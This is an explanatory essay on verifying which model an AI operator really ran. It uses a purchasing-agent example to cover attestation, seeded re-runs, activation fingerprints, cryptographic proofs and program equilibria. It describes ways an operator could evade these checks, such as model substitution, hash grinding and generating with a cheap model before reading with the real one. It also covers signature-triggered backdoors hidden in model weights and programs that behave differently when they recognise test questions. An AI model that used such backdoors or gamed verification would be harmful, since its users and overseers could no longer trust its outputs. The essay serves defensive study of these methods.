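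But the gate makers can gain a lot by trusting Intel and Google instead of Tallow. Tallow saves money every time it serves a cheaper model, while Intel and Google get none of that saving and would have to join a fraud to help. They also have far more future business to lose. The ethresear.ch post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google before leaving for Apple in 2025, as saying that one whistleblower could destroy a "multi-billion dollar business".

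These companies are also few enough for experts to examine closely, whereas nobody is likely to spend a year looking for flaws in Tallow. Google (2023) reviewed the security of Intel's TDX, and NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, tested a Google service with both Google's and Intel's verifiers. Tallow's customers didn't ask Chuang and colleagues to study the chips, but they still benefit from the warning.

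Relying on more companies can make the firm safer or less safe, depending on how many must fail before Tallow can cheat. Suppose each of three companies has a 1% chance of failing the firm in a given year, independently of the others. If any one failure lets Tallow cheat, the risk is about 3%. If Tallow can cheat only when two particular companies both fail, the risk is 0.01%. Apple requires sensitive components to have roots of trust from two independent vendors, to reduce risk in the second way.

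A government could make those failures happen together. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon are all American companies. The ethresear.ch post points to national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. In the author's scenario, officials compel a cloud company to intercept a customer's data and a chipmaker to hand over the keys that protect it. The author admits to speculating that chipmakers keep those keys, and it isn't clear that a power to demand records covers either kind of help. Glaze sees the main value of TEEs as making such forced disclosure too expensive, but a customer might never find out which of them was right.

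No government is likely to go to this trouble over hinges, but the objection is much stronger when states need to trust each other. Gloria Z considers a treaty that lets governments use attestation to check what AI systems their rivals run. The inspected country would have physical access to its own chips and might have influence over their manufacturer. Its rivals would have little reason to accept reports signed with that manufacturer's keys, and there might be no manufacturer that both sides trusted. Gloria Z thinks it would help to have open chip designs and keys derived from tiny physical variations in each chip, which the manufacturer wouldn't have to install. Such hardware is still years away. According to the ethresear.ch post, one project to build a signing chip of this kind has a four-year programme.

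Until then, a customer can spread the risk by sending the same job to operators in several countries. If the operators run the same program and one result differs, the customer knows something is wrong, so a single honest operator can expose the others. The ethresear.ch post notes that each added operator weakens secrecy, because it could leak the data it receives. If the gate makers sent their order to three operators, they would be more likely to catch a substituted model, but three companies would have their $5.00 limit.

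## Re-running and proving a computation

Attestation requires the gate makers to trust a chipmaker and usually a cloud company. They can avoid this in two ways. They or their auditor can repeat the calculation on their own computer and check whether it gives the email that Tallow sent. Or Tallow can send a mathematical proof that running Gemma-4-31B on this prompt gives this email, and the gate makers can check the proof without running the model.

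Re-running and proving a computation both check one particular email. Tests of output distributions check whether a few hundred answers look like Gemma's, so a good enough imitation passes. To pass a re-run or a proof, an imitation would have to produce the same word as Gemma at nearly every point.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Running a language model again on the same prompt rarely produces exactly the same answer, partly because models normally pick words at random. Answers still vary at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely word. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, received the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers.

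Re-running the same computation can give a different result because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Graphics processors keep more digits, but they add up thousands of numbers at a time, and the order depends on the type of processor, the software and how many other customers' requests are in the same batch. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, the other requests can also affect which parts handle a token.

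These differences are usually too small to matter. But if "steel" and "brass" are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and every later word is then based on a different sentence.

Engineers can force the additions into a fixed order. Two runs on the same hardware and software then match exactly, and the verifier only has to compare them. But many operators use several types of processor and their own software, so a verifier needs a way to tell differences caused by rounding from differences caused by running another model.

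### Re-running with a shared seed

A computer calculates its random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so they aren't truly random. If the gate makers and Tallow use the same seed, they get the same random numbers, which removes nearly all the randomness from Gemma's choices. Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, is based on this.

At each point in an email, Gemma gives every possible token $i$ a score $\ell_i$, called a logit. The software adds random noise $g_i$ from the seed, multiplied by the temperature $T$, and picks the token with the highest total:

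$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i.$$

The verifier computes the same totals with a trusted copy of Gemma. If its own choice is $\hat{t}$ and Tallow's email contains $t^*$, the score for that position is

$$\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}.$$

Suppose the totals are 6.10 for "steel", 6.08 for "brass" and 3.20 for "zinc". If Tallow wrote "steel", the score is 0. If it wrote "brass", the score is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. "Zinc" scores 2.90, which is very hard to explain if Tallow ran Gemma with that seed.

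At each position, the verifier computes what Gemma would have written after Tallow's previous words, so one innocent difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. Because the text already exists, the verifier can also process the whole email at once, which is often three to five times faster than writing it. It then caps extreme scores, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs on several types of hardware.

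The experiments used three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of an honest operator's tokens matched the verifier's exactly. The table shows roughly how many tokens the test needed to separate honest from altered services almost perfectly at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| What the operator changed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | About 300 |
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 |
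| The model's working memory compressed to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Up to a few thousand |

If a hinge email is 150 tokens long, two emails might reveal the use of 4-bit weights, but detecting smaller changes to the model could take dozens. More than 95% of a slightly altered model's tokens often match the original's, so most of the email contains no direct evidence of the change.

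The temperature result comes from the two smaller models. With the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier could detect the temperature change only by using the same hardware and software as the operator, because differences between types of processor otherwise hid it. A popular software package from Hugging Face differed from the reference about as much as the compressed working memory did, so the researchers left it out of their main set of honest services. An operator using that package might reasonably object. As with the output tests, somebody has to decide how much variation counts as honest.

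A shared seed also makes the test harder to fool. The researchers slightly adjusted a 4-bit model's temperature so that its words were on average as surprising as the real model's. A test based on average surprisal then did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the model.

Like API-TAIL, this method needs the weights and everything the model read. It also needs the exact rule Tallow's software uses to pick tokens. The firm should choose the seed, since otherwise Tallow could try seeds until one gave an email it preferred. No seed is needed at temperature zero, and customers can already test operators that way, but a dishonest operator could run the real model only for those requests. The researchers didn't test speculative decoding, a common way of saving time in which a small model drafts text for the large one to check.

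### Fingerprints of the calculation

Matching output text is weak evidence that the same computation produced it, so some methods compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally. In *TOPLOC*, from 2025, the operator keeps a compact record of the largest activations as the model runs. A verifier with the weights runs the text through its own copy and checks the resulting activations against the record. The record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space the uncompressed activations would need.

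*TOPLOC* reports no false positives or false negatives in its tests with altered models, prompts and precision. *DiFR* finds that *TOPLOC*'s single threshold for all models misses small changes such as compression. With thresholds fitted to each case, *TOPLOC*'s records revealed 4-bit weights within a few tokens. Activation-DiFR, a rival fingerprint in the *DiFR* paper, needed only two tokens and 25% to 75% less data.

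Both fingerprints have a more basic weakness. They show that the right model has read the text, but a cheaper model could have written it. Tallow could let a small model write the email to the hinge supplier, then run the finished email through Gemma and keep Gemma's activations. The researchers reply that an operator who does this still has to pay for the real model, but by their own figures, reading is three to five times faster than writing. If the small model costs a fifth as much as Gemma, and reading with Gemma costs a quarter as much as writing with it, Tallow still saves 55%. A shared seed prevents this, because the small model's words would have to match the ones Gemma would have chosen.

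### Checking one answer in a hundred

The gate makers needn't re-run everything. Suppose they re-run each answer with a probability of 1%, and a re-run always exposes a substitute. One substituted answer escapes with a probability of 99%, but if Tallow substitutes 300 answers, all of them escape with a probability of

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

Tallow therefore has a 95% chance of getting caught, and the firm has added less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

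A short email may not contain enough tokens to expose a compressed model. If a re-run detects the substitute only half the time, the chance that all 300 answers go undetected is $0.995^{300}$, or 22%. Random checks will also probably miss cheating on a single important answer, such as the one about the $10,000 order, so the firm should re-run every email about a large order and sample the rest.

If Tallow can predict which emails the firm will check, it can run Gemma on only those and never be caught. The firm should therefore choose which emails to check at random from those it has already received.

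A fixed rule for choosing what to check is dangerous even if it looks random. Suppose the firm checks every email whose hash ends in 00, which is one in 256. Tallow can compute the hash before it sends an email, and if the hash ends in 00, it can move a comma and try again. Cryptographers call this grinding. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a system that proves random samples of a calculation, allows for an operator that tries $2^{64}$ times. It takes 105 samples from each of three groups of calculations. If half of the work is false, each sample misses the fraud half the time. All 105 samples in a group miss it with probability $2^{-105}$, and $2^{64}$ attempts raise this to at most $2^{-41}$, or about one in two trillion.

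### Refereed delegation

Two operators may disagree about a result that neither the firm nor its auditor has the resources to recompute. In 2011, Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum showed how a referee with a small computer could settle such a dispute. They called the method refereed delegation.

Suppose Tallow and a rival both run Gemma on the firm's order and get different emails. Each has recorded a hash of its computer's entire state after every one of a billion steps. The referee asks both for the hash at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the first disagreement comes later, and if they differ, it comes earlier. The referee repeats this with the remaining half until, after 30 questions, one step is left. The operators agree on the state before that step and disagree on the state after it. The referee asks for the few numbers that the step uses, checks them against the agreed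 hash, and runs the step to see who was wrong.

The referee never needs the whole model, but at least one operator has to be honest. If Tallow and its rival agree on a false answer, there is no dispute to settle. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) adds that the calculation has to be deterministic. Otherwise, two honest operators could disagree over a rounding error, and the referee would blame the one whose hardware differed from the referee's.

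Running every order twice doubles the computation. The "optimistic" version uses less. Tallow gives its answer alone, and others have a fixed time, perhaps a day, to re-run it and object. This works well for a payment that can wait but is awkward for a negotiation, because the email to the hinge supplier may do harm before anyone objects.

### From random questions to proofs

A proof goes further, since nobody except Tallow needs to run the model. This is possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose Tallow reports that

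$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The firm picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. Multiplying the second matrix by them gives 17 and 23, and multiplying the first matrix by those gives 63 and 143. Multiplying Tallow's answer by 1 and 2 also gives 63 and 143, so the check succeeds. If Tallow had reported 21 instead of 22, the firm would have got 61 instead of 63. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes 125 billion multiplications of single numbers, while the check takes 75 million. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised this check in the 1970s.

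Here too Tallow mustn't be able to predict the questions. If it knew the firm would pick 1 and 2, it could replace both 19 and 22 with 21 and still get 63.

This check still requires the firm to have the matrices. In *Delegating Computation* (2008), Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed how a weak computer could check a long calculation by a powerful one. They arranged the calculation in layers. The powerful computer makes a claim about the last layer, and the weak computer asks a series of random questions that turn it into a claim about the layer before. This repeats until the claim is about the input, and the weak computer can check that claim itself.

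The questions follow an older method called the sumcheck protocol. Suppose Tallow claims that 4,096 numbers add up to $H$. It labels each number with 12 binary digits and finds a polynomial $g$ that gives the number for any label, so the claim is

$$H = \sum_{x_1=0}^{1}\sum_{x_2=0}^{1}\cdots\sum_{x_{12}=0}^{1} g(x_1,x_2,\dots,x_{12}).$$

Tallow sums $g$ over every digit except the first, which leaves a short polynomial $p(x_1)$, and sends that polynomial to the firm. The firm checks that $p(0)+p(1)=H$ and picks a random number $r$. Tallow must then show that the remaining sum, with $x_1$ set to $r$, equals $p(r)$. Each round removes one digit, so after 12 rounds the firm only has to check a single value of $g$.

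If $H$ is false, Tallow has to send a false polynomial to pass the first check. Two different short polynomials agree at only a few points, and in Solberg's system the firm picks from about $2^{124}$ numbers, so Tallow has almost no chance of getting past the next round.

A modern proof of a model's answer has three steps.

1. Tallow commits to the weights by publishing a single hash built from all of them. It can't change the weights afterwards without changing the hash, but it can later prove facts about them.
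2. Tallow turns the calculation into equations. Rounding 100/16 to 6, for example, becomes 100 = 16 × 6 + 4, with a remainder between 0 and 15. Functions that are hard to write as equations become lookups in a fixed table.
3. Tallow proves that all the equations hold, using methods such as sumcheck. To avoid a long exchange of messages, it takes each "random" question from a hash of everything in the proof up to that point.

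The equations use only the remainders after division by a prime number, so different numbers with the same remainder count as equal. If the prime were 31, for example, a cheat could swap 40 and 9. Solberg uses a prime of about two billion and proves that no number in the calculation can grow large enough for this to happen.

If the proof also reveals nothing else, such as the model's weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof. This matters to companies that sell access to closed models.

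### How fast proofs have become

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* compares published systems in 2026 and finds proving times of roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Systems from November 2026 take about 0.02 seconds per token or less, with much larger models than before.

FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several academic partners, proves that answers came from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them used for each token. It handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). At that rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. The only other system that had produced proofs for this model needed 14.3 hours for the same number of tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin,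 2026).

Solberg's system, Sable, proves the computation of Qwen2.5-32B, which is close to Gemma-4-31B in size. The table compares both with zkLLM, a well-known 2024 system. The zkLLM measurements come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
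| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 9 s per 1,000 tokens | 19 MB | 17 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s | No |

FlashProve reaches its speed by proving 24 requests together. A full batch of 1,024-token requests takes nearly four minutes, so a customer may wait much longer than nine seconds.

Proving an answer still takes far more computing than producing it. FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own software takes to run the model. By comparison, a busy server in a TEE loses about 3% of its speed. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so proving eight emails about a $10,000 hinge order would cost only about 50 cents. But an operator with a thin margin on millions of cheap answers could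 not afford that price. Proving a random 1% of answers could raise its computing bill by 40% to 90%, whereas re-running 1% would add less than 1%.

Some researchers prove only parts of each calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen layers of a model, and its tests include a single run with Llama-2-70B. *Towards Verifiable AI* goes further and reveals only a random path through the model's calculations. Its proof is larger than zkLLM's, at about 3.4 MB, but the operator commits to the whole calculation in 6 milliseconds and the customer checks the proof in 12 milliseconds. These methods take much less computation than proving the whole calculation, but they can miss a change that affects only a small part of it.

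### Proving the model that customers actually use

FlashProve and Sable avoid the rounding problem by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg argues that operators should serve this version to their customers to avoid the nondeterminism of ordinary models. Song objects that operators don't run this version. An honest operator that serves the ordinary model will sometimes produce a different token than the whole-number version would, and then can't prove its answer.

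Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. That doesn't make it much worse at its job, because many of the changed tokens may be equally good. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general exam and a set of mathematics problems. I would accept that loss for a purchasing agent, but Tallow would have to advertise the version it serves.

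Song's system instead lets the operator run the ordinary model and proves that random parts of the calculation are correct to within rounding. By default, though, it can accept an answer in which just under half of the tokens break the sampling rule. An operator that sent the whole request to a cheaper model would still fail. But if Tallow were colluding with a supplier, it could run Gemma correctly and then change "$4.30" to "$4.90" in the finished email, and the proof would probably pass. Song states that the system may miss such small changes. The system is also at an earlier stage, and a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters takes 450 seconds.

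By default, FlashProve proves only one token, the most likely one to follow a given text. It can also check every token of a saved answer, but by a looser standard, and it doesn't check random sampling. Sable covers every token of the answer, the random choices and where the model stopped, so it would catch the altered price. These comparisons come from Solberg, who developed Sable and so has a stake in them.

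Finally, the proof is only as reliable as the software that checks it. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The team calls its work "intermediate progress", and Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree.

### What a correct calculation leaves unproved

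| Method | Who needs the weights | Extra computing | When the firm gets the result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running with a shared seed | Operator and verifier | One fast pass per checked answer | Whenever the verifier runs it | Subtle changes in short answers |
| Stored activations | Operator and verifier | The same, plus a small record | Whenever the verifier runs it | Which model wrote the text |
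| Refereed delegation | At least two operators | One or more extra runs | After any dispute | Collusion |
| Full proof | Operator only | About 40 to 95 times the original run | Often minutes later | Differences between the proved version and the original |

None of these methods keeps the firm's order secret from Tallow. Song says a proof shows that the operator has a valid record of the calculation, but not which processor ran it. Tallow could prove every email correctly and still send the firm's $5.00 limit to a supplier. A sound TEE would protect better against that.

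Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a provider that commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. The commitment alone doesn't show that the model is the one the provider advertises. With Gemma, anyone can check this by downloading the weights, converting them to whole numbers by the published method and calculating the hash that Sable would use. With a closed model, the commitment shows only that the weights haven't changed, much like a hash in an attestation report, and the provider could have committed to a cheaper model from the start. An outside evaluator could test the model and check proofs of its answers, which would tie the test results to a particular commitment.

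The prompt raises a similar problem. A proof shows that the model produced this email from a particular input. If the firm can see the whole input, it can check that Tallow hasn't changed its order. But Tallow's agent may add private instructions, which could include one to accept the supplier's second offer. Gemma would follow it, and the proof would still be valid. Song's system commits to the hidden prompt along with the weights, which has the same benefits and limits as hashing a private prompt inside a TEE.

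Web search results and tool results are also inputs to the computation. If Tallow invents a catalogue page listing the cheapest hinge at $4.80, Gemma will reason correctly from a false price, and both a re-run and a proof will confirm that the computation was correct. Cryptographic tools called oracles can show that a page came from a certain website. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that an oracle can't ensure that the website is right. Their example is a weather report, but a supplier's website could just as easily show an out-of-date price.

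## From known code to predictable conduct

Even if every check succeeds, and both the gate makers and the hinge supplier know for certain which program wrote Tuesday's email, they still have to work out what that program will do on Wednesday. Allen and colleagues distinguish doubt about whether the stated program produced an automated decision from doubt about whether that program does what its user intended. One of their examples is a self-driving car that should stop at stop signs. Attestation or a proof could confirm that the car's program processed the camera images, but not that it would recognise a stop sign covered in snow.

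Being certain which code an agent runs is most useful when somebody can read that code and predict how the agent will behave. This is easiest when the program is only a few lines long.

### Two programs that can read each other

The gate makers' purchasing agent and the supplier's sales agent have to agree on a delivery schedule. Each can be frank about its side's costs or bluff. The table shows what each side gains, in hundreds of dollars, with the gate makers' gain first.

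| | Supplier's agent is frank | Supplier's agent bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's agent is frank | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Firm's agent bluffs | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gains more by bluffing, whatever the other does, so two self-interested agents that meet only once will both bluff and gain 1 each, although each would gain 3 if both were frank. Game theorists call being frank "cooperating" and bluffing "defecting".

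In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed that the players can escape the dilemma if each submits a program to a shared computer and the programs can read each other. His program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, the texts match and each player gains 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gains at most 1, so neither player can do better by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium.

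Two attested agents could make the same comparison remotely by exchanging measurements. But requiring the texts to match exactly makes the test fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that a C++ version and a Python version of the same agent would defect against each other. The purchasing agent and the sales agent would also fail the test, since they work for different companies and have different prompts.

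Later designs respond to what the other program does rather than to how its text reads. One of them searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't, so no opponent can take advantage of it. Two copies of this program will cooperate if the length limit is generous enough, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic: if a logical system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it has a short enough proof, both copies will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both copies cooperate, and a generous enough limit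 lets both copies find that proof.

A simpler design cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but every level has a 5% chance of ending the chain. The chain runs through 20 programs on average and ends in cooperation. A program that always defects gets an average payoff of only 1.2 against this design. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that the design also works against programs that are hard to interpret. However, running the simulation requires a working copy of the other program. A supplier with a copy of the purchasing agent could find the firm's price limit by making the copy one offer after another.

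### When the text is only a claim

In Tennenholtz's model, one computer both reads and runs the programs, so nobody can submit one program and run another. Agents hosted on different companies' servers have no such computer. Suppose Tallow sends the supplier the text of the cooperative program but runs one that always defects. The supplier's program finds that the texts match and cooperates, so Tallow's side gains 5 instead of 3.

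Now suppose the supplier's agent checks the claim before it acts, catches a false one with probability $v$, and then defects. A false claim is worth

$$5(1-v) + 1\cdot v = 5 - 4v$$

on average. Honesty pays if this is at most 3, so $v$ must be at least one half. If a lone defector could gain 9 instead of 5, $v$ would have to be at least three quarters. These thresholds are far higher than the fraction of a per cent that can deter a patient operator with repeat customers, because a cheat caught here loses only one deal.

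The check also has to finish before the supplier's agent acts, because a cryptographic proof that arrives four minutes later can't change a move already made. A deposit can make up for the delay. If a later check catches half of all false claims, a deposit of 4 is just enough, since cheating then earns 5 − 2 = 3 on average.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the problem. If each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, and neither player randomises, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game without readable programs. Here, that means mutual defection. The paper gives black-box testing as an example, because a player that can recognise the test questions can behave differently on all others.

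They also simulated cases between seeing nothing and seeing everything. Eight short programs played a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against random opponents, and the more successful programs became more common. Each program received partial information about which opponent it faced, on a scale from 0 to 1, and cooperated only if it was confident enough that the opponent deserved it. Cooperation appeared suddenly as the information level rose. When the required confidence was 80%, every population ended in mutual defection at a level of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. At 50% confidence the jump came at 0.14, and at 100% the programs cooperated only when they could identify their opponents exactly. These values depend on the choice of programs and payoffs, but they suggest that a slightly better check can sometimes greatly increase cooperation.

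Economists studied hidden instructions long before anyone used software agents. Suppose the supplier can quote $4.20 or $4.80 per hinge, and the gate makers would rather pay $4.80 than go without. If they could show the supplier an unchangeable instruction to refuse anything above $4.20, the supplier would quote $4.20. If the supplier couldn't see the instruction, the gate makers could claim to have given it and still let their agent accept $4.80, so the supplier would have little reason to believe them and would quote $4.80.

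Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a contract outsiders can't see doesn't change the possible equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that principal and delegate have the same preferences over income and effort and that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating a delegate. When these conditions fail, a hidden contract can still serve as a commitment. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also describe situations in which secret delegation helps. Its value depends on whether the delegate gets instructions or incentives, whether the game is repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement. A purchasing agent follows instructions and may repeat much the same negotiation thousands of times, so Katz's result may not apply to it. But an operator that wants the full benefit of a commitment still has a good reason to make it visible.

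### Commitments seen through noise

Even a good check is sometimes wrong. Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that even the slightest chance of such an error removes the advantage of committing first. The payoffs below come from a similar game that Huck and Müller (1998) used in a laboratory experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. The story about hinges is added here. The firm loads either a tough or a flexible negotiating program, and the supplier then gives way or holds out. The firm's payoff is again listed first.

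| | Supplier gives way | Supplier holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Tough program | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Flexible program | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the supplier can see which program the firm has loaded, the firm should load the tough one. The supplier then does better by giving way, and the firm gets 4.80. If the firm loaded the flexible program, the supplier would hold out and the firm would get 3.20.

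Now suppose the supplier gets a report about the program that is wrong 1% of the time. If the supplier is sure that the firm has loaded the tough program, it will treat a report of "flexible" as a mistake and give way. But then the firm can load the flexible program and get 6.40, so the supplier shouldn't have been sure. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, the firm loads the flexible program and the supplier ignores the report and holds out.

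Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on excluding randomised strategies. With 1% noise, there is an equilibrium in which the firm loads the tough program 99% of the time. A report of "flexible" is then as likely to be wrong as right. The supplier always gives way after a report of "tough", but only 49% of the time after a report of "flexible". The firm earns 4.78 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation.

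Huck and Müller's results favour this reply. They had economics students play the game for five rounds, with 20 students in the firm's role at each noise level. In the last round, at 1% noise, 19 of the 20 chose the equivalent of the tough program, and at 10% noise, 14 did. The stakes were small and the setting was a lecture room, but the results suggest that an attestation scheme with occasional errors could keep most of its value.

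*The Fragility of Commitment* finds that a small cost of checking has the same effect in theory as a small error. A supplier that is sure the firm has loaded the tough program has no reason to pay for a check, so the firm can load a different program unnoticed. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value when the players are less than perfectly rational. The problem may be small for software that checks every report automatically in milliseconds, but it is more serious for paid audits, because customers who feel sure of an operator may stop ordering them.

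### Code that nobody can predict

A short program can be hard to predict. Duclaux and colleagues discuss one that defects if it can prove that its opponent is a certain named program, and otherwise cooperates. They pair it with the program that searches for a proof, up to a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate. The first program certainly cooperates in this match, but to prove this in advance, the second has to prove that the first program's search will fail. Whether that proof fits within the length limit depends on an open problem in logic. Anyone can read both programs in a minute, but Duclaux and colleagues could establish only that the second will cooperate if the proof is short enough and defect if it isn't.

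The difficulty is far greater with a large language model. The gate makers could check all 31 billion numbers in Gemma-4-31B against the published file and still not know whether the model will keep a secret. None of the numbers is an instruction about price limits. The model's conduct comes from billions of multiplications together, and researchers learn about it mainly by running the model and watching what it does. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a wide gap between their programs and such networks, and expect mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations, to help.

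Knowing the exact weights is still useful because earlier tests of the same file remain relevant. The firm can also investigate a bad deal by giving the same model the same conversation again and trying small changes. But the firm learns only about the conversations it tries.

### Hidden behaviour in compilers and weights

Somebody may also have deliberately hidden behaviour in a program. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described one way to do this in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that turns the source code programmers write into a file the computer can run. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password that would open any account.

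Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this alteration, so Thompson added a second, which made the compiler insert both whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He compiled this version once and then removed both alterations from the source code. From then on, the compiler's clean source code produced a corrupt compiler, which compiled the login program's clean source code into a program with a secret password.

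Thompson's demonstration proves that reading source code doesn't establish what the compiled program does. This weakens the assurance from a reproducible build. If Tallow and the auditor use the same corrupt compiler, they get the same measurement, and the auditor wrongly concludes that Tallow's server runs only what the source code describes. An expert can find such tampering by examining the compiled file directly. David Wheeler later developed another method, in which a tester compiles the compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source code again, and compares the final file with the official compiler. If the official compiler hasn't been tampered with and its builds are reproducible, the two files are identical. Thompson's trick would produce a difference unless the second compiler contained it too.

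A neural network has no source code in this sense, so a dishonest developer can hide behaviour in its weights. One way is to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give whatever answer its creator wants. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved two theorems about backdoors in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications into "approve" and "reject".

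The first covers testers who can only send inputs and read answers. The dishonest developer adds a component that changes the answer when it finds a valid digital signature hidden in small details of the input, such as the last digits of some numbers. The tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. A tester who could inspect the network might notice the extra component.

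The second theorem covers testers who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple networks in which the developer draws many of the weights at random and leaves them fixed. A dishonest developer can instead choose these weights so that they contain a backdoor. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish these weights from honest ones, so no efficient test can reliably find every backdoor in every kind of network. But the theorem doesn't cover the way companies train large language models, and it isn't evidence that any particular model has a backdoor.

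In the purchasing example, a favoured supplier might put a signature in the reference number of its quotation, which would make the agent accept any price. An auditor could try a billion random reference numbers without finding this backdoor. If Tallow provably runs the published Gemma weights, and its own code contains no such check, the gate makers at least know that Tallow didn't add a backdoor, and they have to trust only Gemma's developer. They would have to trust Tallow if it had trained its own model and published only a hash.

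### Whether opaque systems can trust each other's promises

People may not be able to tell from a model's weights what it will do, and Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that more capable AI systems will be able to verify one another's commitments this way either. Leskelä thinks future systems may well be as messy as today's, unlike the elegant designs that early writers on AI safety often imagined inspecting each other's code. They would then be as hard for one another to read as human minds are. They might even understand one another less well than humans do, because humans share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living together, while different companies' systems could differ in almost every respect.

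Greater intelligence may not be enough to overcome this. Leskelä points to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Scientists had mapped their connections, but after years of work they still understood little about how the worm behaves. A system could perhaps rebuild itself in a more readable form to win other systems' trust. But it might first change its surroundings, for example by leaving behind a second program with different orders, which an inspection of the rebuilt system wouldn't find. Dividing a system into modules may not help either, because an untrustworthy system can misuse a trustworthy module.

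Leskelä also gives reasons for hope. Systems that gain from trade would have a motive to become more transparent, and might discover designs that are both efficient and readable. Several systems could jointly build a much more powerful arbitrator to judge their promises, though it might cost more than the trade was worth. Trust could also pass through intermediaries. If one agent shares many components with a second, and the second has a long history with a third, the first and third might reach an agreement through the second.

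For a purchasing agent, the most practical of the mechanisms Leskelä considers is a simple automatic one, separate from the complicated system it restrains. Tallow could surround Gemma with a short program that stores the $5.00 limit and blocks any order above it. An auditor could read this program, and attestation could show that it ran. The program could also hide the limit from Gemma and report only whether each offer is acceptable. Gemma couldn't reveal the limit in that case, though a supplier might still find it by making a series of offers.

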